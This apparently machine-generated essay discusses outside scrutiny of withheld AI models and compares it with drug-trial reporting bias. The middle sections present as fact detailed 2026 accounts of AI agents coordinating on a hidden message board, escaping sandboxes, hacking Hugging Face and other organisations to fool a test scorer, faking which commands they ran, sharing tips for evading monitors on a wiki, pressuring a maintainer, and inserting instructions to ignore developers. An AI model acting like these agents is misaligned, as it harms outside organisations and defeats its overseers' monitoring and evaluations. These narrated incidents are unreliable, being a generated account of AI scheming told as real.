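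| Audit task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detect a developer who passes off the answer to another input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to a first hidden layer, with a modest gain from more data and computing power |

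The classifiers were tiny by commercial standards, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. Still, the pattern is plausible. Anyone who can pay for enough queries can check a commercial model for discrimination, but a company that is manipulating its answers could fool a customer indefinitely. On types of lie that were not in the probes' training data, deeper access to the model sometimes did not improve the results, while more computing power continued to help.

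Debate about access to withheld models tends to focus on giving a few evaluators very deep access. For some questions, many researchers with shallow access and a large allowance of queries would do as well or better. A company could give a few hundred academics this kind of access to a withheld model, let them choose their own questions and give up any right to edit their papers. A model's answers can help outsiders copy it, and an academic might leak a way around the safeguards, but the risk is smaller than that of a general release.

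Invited evaluators don't always get deep access. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could not even query the main model involved, which customers can do with any model on sale.

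The evidence suggests that neither group can replace the other. Experts with deep access find things that customers would miss, particularly in a company's procedures and the workings of its models. Customers ask questions that nobody commissioned, compare companies with each other and publish without negotiating. An arrangement with six evaluators could keep most of the technical skill in outside research and still lose much of its usefulness.

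### Protection for people who look for flaws

Buying access doesn't always give a researcher permission to test. Terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, and a company can close the account of someone who does. The book experiments needed a jailbreak for two of the four models. A researcher who depends on an account for other work has a reason to avoid such experiments, and a cautious university might well have advised against them.

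A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith, typically by ruling out lawsuits or account bans over the research. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and AI companies adopt "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect only researchers who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone causes real harm and nobody is legally responsible. Requiring good practice makes sense, because a person who wants a model's help with a weapon could also claim to be testing it. In January 2026 the idea was still a recommendation, and researchers' protection seems to depend largely on what each company tolerates.

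AI researchers have borrowed a practice from software security called flaw disclosure, in which they tell a company about a problem before telling the public. Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited the customary 90 days, which gave the companies time to make repairs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The researchers published anyway, which the companies had no power to prevent.

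Coordinated disclosure would give researchers a shared channel to report a flaw once and reach every company it might affect. The book experiments show why that would be useful, since one simple procedure worked to some degree on models from four companies. They also show that, for now, researchers can manage by notifying each company separately and setting their own deadline.

Neither reform alone would do much to open a withheld model to outside scrutiny. A safe harbour protects people who already have access, and a disclosure channel is useful only once someone has found a flaw. A channel could still help indirectly if companies agreed to test their internal models, as well as the ones they sell, for each reported flaw. A report about last year's product could then lead a company to test a model that only it can run.

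### Older and open models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't get the strongest model can study one that resembles it. Open-weight models are especially attractive because nobody can withdraw or silently change a copy that a researcher has downloaded. Goyal and colleagues used open models for their lie-detection experiment because they needed every level of access.

The book experiments are a good test of how far results from open-weight models carry over to commercial ones. Cooper and others had earlier extracted long passages from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ahmed and colleagues then tested commercial models, mainly on books that Llama had memorised. Llama was a good guide to which books to try, and the commercial models also reproduced memorised text. But no one could have predicted from the Llama results that Claude would reproduce 95.8% of a book and GPT-4.1 only 4.0%.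 The researchers say that open-weight results "do not naturally translate" to commercial systems, which have additional safeguards.

A finding about one model is most likely to hold for a stronger model when both share its cause. Companies train their models on similar kinds of text and by similar methods, so a weakness that comes from the training data will probably appear in several of them. The size of the effect is much less likely to hold. Reassuring results are the least likely to hold, because a weak model may be harmless only because it lacks the ability to do harm.

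This matters most for deception. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger language models are better at concealing what they know. It also reports a gap in what auditors can reliably establish from a model's answers alone, and recommends giving auditors the weights of new models. If concealment improves with size, a detector that works on a model with 70 billion parameters could fail on a much larger one. Researchers can partly guard against this by testing the detector on models of several sizes. If it gets steadily worse as the models grow, they have reason to doubt it would work on the withheld model, though they still can't measure how well it would do there.

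The age of the stand-in also matters. When it is only a few months behind the withheld model, as in the lags measured in 2026, many of its weaknesses probably persist in the newer model. But an average lag hides sudden jumps in capability, and companies are most likely to withhold a model after such a jump. A safeguarded version of the same model, such as Fable, is a better stand-in than any older model.

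Public models would be far more informative stand-ins for a withheld model if someone occasionally tested the withheld model too. Suppose outside researchers develop a test of how often models invent software packages, using ten public models. An evaluator inside the company could run the same test on the withheld model and publish a single number. That would take perhaps a day, reveal no trade secrets and show how well the public models' results predict the withheld model's.

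### Results that outsiders can check without the model

People without access to an unreleased model can still check some of what it produces. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, after working with the unreleased research version of Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step.

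The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Mathematicians only had to confirm that the short statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis, and software could check the rest. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

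Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the proof separately and described the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Rubinstein published the scripts so anyone can repeat the work. When Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, it also passed. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide is already 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen assumptions it does not prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

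Checking the proof in Lean is about as good as independent scrutiny gets. It required no access to Claude and no trust in Anthropic, and it would have worked just as well if the model had been trying to deceive everyone. But it covers only the mathematics. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". Lean would accept the same code whether Claude had done nearly everything or Alpöge had supplied the main ideas.

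An earlier result has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude produced a formal proof that anyone can check, but readers have to rely on Anthropic for the account of how Claude reached the result.

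A dispute in biology shows what happens when people question that account. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

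Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

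Other biologists can look for the pattern in the same DNA sequences and test in a laboratory what the enzymes do. Dated files in Copenhagen could show who described the pattern first. But to find out how much Claude did alone, outsiders would need the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave, the agents' logs and a record of what the model had seen in training, all of which Anthropic holds. Running the search again on a model for sale would not show what Claude did alone, because the finding is now public and newer models may have learned about it.

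How much a model can do alone is also the thing people most need to know about a withheld model, since much of the worry is about models that carry out AI research with little human help. A verified proof shows that a person and a model together solved one problem, but not how often the model fails, and a company will naturally announce the successes. The proof would look the same whether the model had attempted two famous problems or a thousand, although a model that solved one of two would be far more capable.

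An embedded evaluator is much better placed than the public to find this out, because the evaluator could count the failed attempts, read the instructions and set the model a new problem with no published answer. Anthropic could have arranged such a trial before it announced the enzyme, which would have left much less to dispute.

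## How failures come to light when a model has no customers

An evaluator inside a company can count a model's failures only if somebody has noticed them. When a model is on sale, that person is often a customer. Failures also come to light when an outside victim discovers the damage, the company's monitoring raises an alert, an invited evaluator finds a problem, an employee speaks out, or a law requires the company to report what it knows.

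When a company withholds a model, it has no customers to discover failures, apart from any partners it chooses, and most other ways of discovering them become more limited. An outside victim can reveal a failure only if the model does harm beyond the company's own computers. Evaluators need an invitation, and the company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. Its monitoring and staff therefore have to find most failures.

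A withheld model may still get heavy use. Companies run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more in testing, according to Mills's September article about security incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI (*Scoop*, 2026). But few of those runs involve a person who would complain if the model failed. So the number of runs matters less than the chance that someone recognises a failure when it happens.

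### What a clean test record can prove

If a fault appears once in a million independent uses, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of showing it. In 100 million uses, it would almost certainly appear, about 100 times on average.

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can use the rule of three to put a limit on the failure rate. The tester asks how high the rate p could be before a clean record had only a 5% chance of happening:

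(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, 100,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 3 in 100,000. A model right at that limit would fail about 3,000 times in 100 million uses. To get the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need three million clean tests.

Testers can improve these odds if they know when a fault is likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If setting impossible tasks made a one-in-a-million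 fault 47 times as common, 100,000 tests would have about a 99% chance of catching it. But OpenAI worked out how much the impossible tasks mattered only after the attack.

Wide use reveals far fewer faults when people don't recognise or report them. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million uses and one in 1,000 people who meet it reports it. 100 million uses would then produce about 100 failures but only a 10% chance of a report. Running 100,000 tests with somebody watching each one would give about the same chance of catching the fault. Some faults are hard to miss. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes a model on sale that deleted users' files and whole databases. Invented figures are easier to overlook. One of OpenAI's models made up earnings data when it could not find the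 real numbers, and a user in a hurry might have accepted the invented ones.

The assumption that uses are independent also fails when agents talk to each other. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading each other's messages, so counting them as hundreds of separate failures would be misleading. A tester who runs agents one at a time could miss this kind of failure no matter how many tests they run.

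### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the events began in May, when the company was training several such models. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a software store they all shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. Some also found ways to reach the internet through the store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them offline.

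OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch this early. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, rebuilt it and wiped the message board in the process. The leaders handling the problem did not understand the message board's significance, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

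A day later the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using login details they had found on the public internet and flaws they discovered in its systems. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring that uses language models to sort security alerts, and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but said it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

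On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a cluster of computers. The next day responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those login details after a break-in, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

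OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion nine days after it started and 69 days after the first note on the message board. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from separate activity on its own network, so the company would probably have found something wrong even without Hugging Face. But it might not have learned about the break-in, and outsiders would have had no independent account to compare with OpenAI's.

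Customers probably would not have caught this behaviour if the model had been on sale. OpenAI later measured how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells with those protections in place, also took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it.

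OpenAI disclosed the details in stages. The Record noted that its first statement left out what data the agents had reached and how long they had had access. A week later, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, revealed that the agents had also broken into a customer's application on its platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The August report covers both intrusions, the missed signals and the attack on OpenAI's own network, but omits the instructions that researchers gave the agents (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

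OpenAI now plans to have a second AI system read the reasoning of any model connected to tools, and wants staff to be told of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the monitor after it knew what to look for. The written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, also reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

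### What METR's investigation added

METR published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

The investigation also explained the agents' motive more fully than OpenAI's technical report, which says the models "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's shorter account also describes this, and adds that its version of the scorer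 made no such check. The agents gained nothing from the attack. Their motive matters for designing a safer test, because hiding the answers better would not have removed their main reason to attack.

METR also looked for attempts to hide evidence. In at least 7% of transcripts, the agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These were small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. METR did not see them successfully alter the original records, but could not rule it out.

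OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site with a selected set of about 285 transcripts. After METR raised questions about the data in its early drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This cooperation improved the report a good deal, and METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

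The three investigators could not read that much material by hand, so they analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed. An outside team with a different model might have avoided this problem, though some commercial models would have refused the work. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model for its own investigation because commercial models' safeguards blocked the attack records.

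The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Its report can't explain why OpenAI missed the warnings in May and June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that. As with its Frontier Risk Report, METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected some editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that dozens of people with no relationship to OpenAI should have investigated for as long as they needed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

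### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

For about two months, OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others how to find a backup.

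OpenAI agents edited a German wiki in May and June, but nobody outside the company seems to have understood what the edits were until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. Employees then told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, but denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

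The researchers could investigate without access to the model or an invitation because the agents had written on a public website. The moderators had seen the edits long before but treated them as a nuisance. They had no particular reason to suspect an AI company, so they did not recognize the failure or report it.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment like others it had already shared. It also said that neither the company nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. Both claims may be sincere, but the public learned about this case from outsiders and staff, after OpenAI had chosen not to mention it.

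### Failures found by testers and users

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intrusions had gone undetected earlier in the year. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one intrusion in 47,000 runs. If the runs were independent, an evaluator who ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one.

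In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not offer for general sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The results were public by 4 August. The models had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In one case Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says this incident did no harm.

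The institute still had access to Mythos 5, so it could replay the scenario with changes, and it described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved. METR could not run experiments like these on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

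The institute's test is the best evidence here that invited evaluators can find serious failures in a withheld model. It was also partly lucky, because the agents did something visible on the real internet. Testing in a sealed environment would have been safer for everyone else, but the evaluators might have found less.

Users exposed a different failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Users posted examples online, including one in which it praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI finished the update on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday.

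*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. User feedback had also contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had started to train the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being flattered. Public use exposed the fault because some users found it absurd or alarming and said so publicly.

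A withheld model could also flatter its users. If it praised a researcher's badly designed safety experiment, the researcher might well be pleased. A few thousand employees who share the company's goals are less likely to object than millions of outside users, and their objections are less likely to reach the public.

### When a company has to report a failure

The reporting duties now in place differ on nearly every point.

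| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
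| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by the office |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Nothing automatically |
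| OpenAI's own procedure | Suspected misalignment that staff flag and reviewers decide to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | The public | OpenAI's account |

The Hugging Face attack fell outside California's rules, as the law's author has conceded, but apparently within Europe's. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into any of the EU's categories. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about it, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to one of them, the company refused to answer. Senator Blumenthal (2026) later asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment.

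These laws mostly don't cover harm that stays inside the company. Suppose a withheld model secretly corrupts its successor's training data, but nobody outside the company is hurt, at least for now. California's clause on deception comes closest to covering this, but it would apply only if the company concluded that the model had deceived it and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules would apply if this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company could dispute if the model had permission to edit the files.

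OpenAI's procedure has a much lower threshold. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six incidents that the company disclosed when it announced the procedure in September. In one, an unreleased model had inserted instructions to ignore its developers into its own summaries of earlier work. None of the laws would clearly have required OpenAI to publish this. But the earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI can also change the procedure or stop using it.

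California's and the EU's deadlines for reporting an incident start when a company discovers or becomes aware of it, but it is unclear whose awareness should count. One team at OpenAI saw agents misusing the internet in late May, while the people in charge of security did not understand what was happening until July. If the deadline depended only on when senior managers understood the problem, a company would benefit from keeping them uninformed. But companies would send regulators many false alarms if any employee's first suspicion were enough.

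Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public. These include unsuccessful attempts and tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have caused real harm. A regulator could not do much with that many separate reports. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. If regulators could inspect the full log, they could also check which cases a company had judged minor.

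### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees may be the only people who know that a withheld model has failed. Staff told Reuters about the wiki, and an OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Employees who speak to the press risk their jobs and may be breaking confidentiality agreements.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

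An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else might not qualify for that protection, although more general whistleblower laws could help. The danger also has to be serious. Most of what the agents did on the German wiki probably wouldn't be serious enough, so an employee who reported it would have had to argue that OpenAI had broken the law. The public learned what OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki through disclosures to journalists, which SB 53 does not protect. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but those rules help less when the failure isn't a breach.

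Company policies can cover more. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all personnel, lets them report anonymously and forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. Under the September procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident and can appeal to senior leadership if they think the company is wrong to keep it private. An appeal would help if a middle manager had buried the report, but in the wiki case, staff said the pressure to keep quiet came from executives.

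## What happened in medicine when drug companies controlled the trial data

A leak to a journalist can expose one hidden incident, but it seldom shows how a company's published results compare with all its tests. Outsiders have hardly been able to make that comparison for AI, but medical researchers have made it many times because drug companies had to give their results to regulators, and sometimes to courts, even when they did not publish them.

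Drug companies had reputations to protect, and thousands of doctors read their papers, so their record is a fair test of whether a company that controls the evidence will present it honestly.

### How a sponsor runs a trial

A clinical trial of a drug usually compares patients who take it with similar patients who take a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The sponsor, normally the drug's manufacturer, pays for the trial and writes its plan, called the protocol. The protocol sets out in advance what doctors will measure and names a primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the drug worked.

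In a drug trial, doctors at one or more hospitals treat the patients and record what happens to each on a case report form. The forms go to the sponsor, whose staff sort the side effects into standard categories, analyse the data and write a clinical study report that can run to thousands of pages. A journal article of perhaps ten pages may follow, and that is all most doctors ever see. An AI company's logs, internal assessment of a model and published report form a similar chain.

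Readers can't tell from the names on an article who was in charge of the trial. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an account of ghostwriting in medicine, describes a researcher who was an author on a trial of the painkiller Vioxx. The researcher said that Merck, the manufacturer, had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft of the article.

Reporting bias occurs when the results of a study affect whether or how anyone reports it. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, found examples in the treatment of 40 conditions. They also cite reviews that compared articles with the original protocols and found that the article had added, dropped or changed a primary outcome in 40% to 60% of cases.

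### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and later report the results on the measurements it originally promised to make. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to what medical journals published about them. "Questionable" in the table means neither positive nor clearly negative.

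| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, 38 of 74 trials (51%) showed that it did.

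All 11 trials in the fourth column failed on the primary outcome, and the articles highlighted some other result. Two reported the failed outcome less prominently and nine left it out, so careful reading would not have helped much. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which examined a larger set of 105 trials, notes that nobody could have identified such cases without the FDA's reviews.

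Turner and colleagues also measured how much the drugs' benefit had grown in print. They used the effect size,

g = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how much patients differ from each other. The journals gave an average effect size of 0.41 and the FDA's files gave 0.31, so the published benefit was about a third too large. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, that is the difference between 3.3 points and 2.5. The drugs still beat placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to believe. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

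The FDA's own numbers gave an effect size of 0.37 for the published trials alone. Roughly speaking, leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and favourable reporting of the others raised it from 0.37 to 0.41. If AI companies had to publish every evaluation but could write it up as they liked, missing results would no longer be a problem, but favourable reporting still would be.

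Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or whether journals had rejected them. McGauran and colleagues cite a follow-up of 124 unpublished studies, which found that journals had rejected only six. Researchers who never submitted their work mostly blamed negative results or a lack of interest, time or money. Much of the bias could arise this way, without anyone deciding to deceive doctors.

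The problem has since shrunk. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer drugs, approved after new rules on registering trials had begun to take effect. The inflation had fallen by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. But only 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive had been published in a form that agreed with the FDA, compared with all 15 positive ones. In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy wrote about a trial of another antidepressant in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*. A leading psychiatry journal had published the trial as positive, though the FDA considered it negative. Kennedy spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to establish the discrepancy.

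All 12 drugs in the original study had reached the market, so the study could not show what happened to the evidence on drugs that companies had abandoned.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. In the trial, known as Study 329, 275 patients received paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the company's records and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for these patients.

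The protocol defined a meaningful difference as 4 points on a depression scale. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6, which could easily have arisen by chance. None of the other outcomes named in the protocol showed a significant benefit either.

The 2001 article's significant results came from four measurements that were not in the protocol. In its study report, the company said it had added them in an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but never received it.

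The timing matters because the study report tested 28 measurements. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measurement, the chance that it appears to work on at least one of 28 is

1 − 0.95^28 ≈ 0.76.

Measurements on the same patients tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower. But a company that can choose its outcomes after seeing the data will often find a favorable result to report.

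The new analysis and the company's own study report agreed entirely on whether the drug worked. The correct numbers were already on file, and anyone who could compare the report with the protocol could have seen that the drug had failed. METR could make a similar comparison because it had access to Anthropic's private risk estimates, though the difference there was much smaller.

Harms were harder to establish because the company's report was incomplete, and its coding system could classify suicidal thoughts or acts as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues therefore asked for the original case report forms, about 77,000 pages. GSK let them read the forms only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that one person had to do nearly all the work. They reviewed the forms for only 93 of the 275 patients and found at least 1,000 pages missing. Even so, they found 23 harmful events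 in patients on paroxetine that the company's listings had left out, 12 of them psychiatric. They concluded that the drug had increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

Some of these reviewers had come together because they doubted the 2001 article, so they were not neutral. They acknowledged this and made their data available for others to check. GSK maintained that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of the doctors who signed it and was not false or misleading.

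An AI investigator should expect the same problem with summaries. If staff have logged an agent's sabotage as an ordinary software error, an honest summary of the log will omit the sabotage, and only someone who reads the original transcripts can correct the omission.

Correcting the record on Study 329 took much longer than running the trial. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable results. The company had run at least five trials of paroxetine in young people and published one, according to McGauran and colleagues. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the drug unlawfully for adolescents. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal that published the trial first attached a warning to the article in September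 2025, by which time other papers had cited it 451 times. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the lawsuit that seemed to have prompted the warning, and that in April 2026 the journal still had not finished its review or retracted the article.

### The full reports on Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, for an influenza pandemic. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had accepted that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that this conclusion relied on a company-funded summary of ten trials, most of which had never been published in full.

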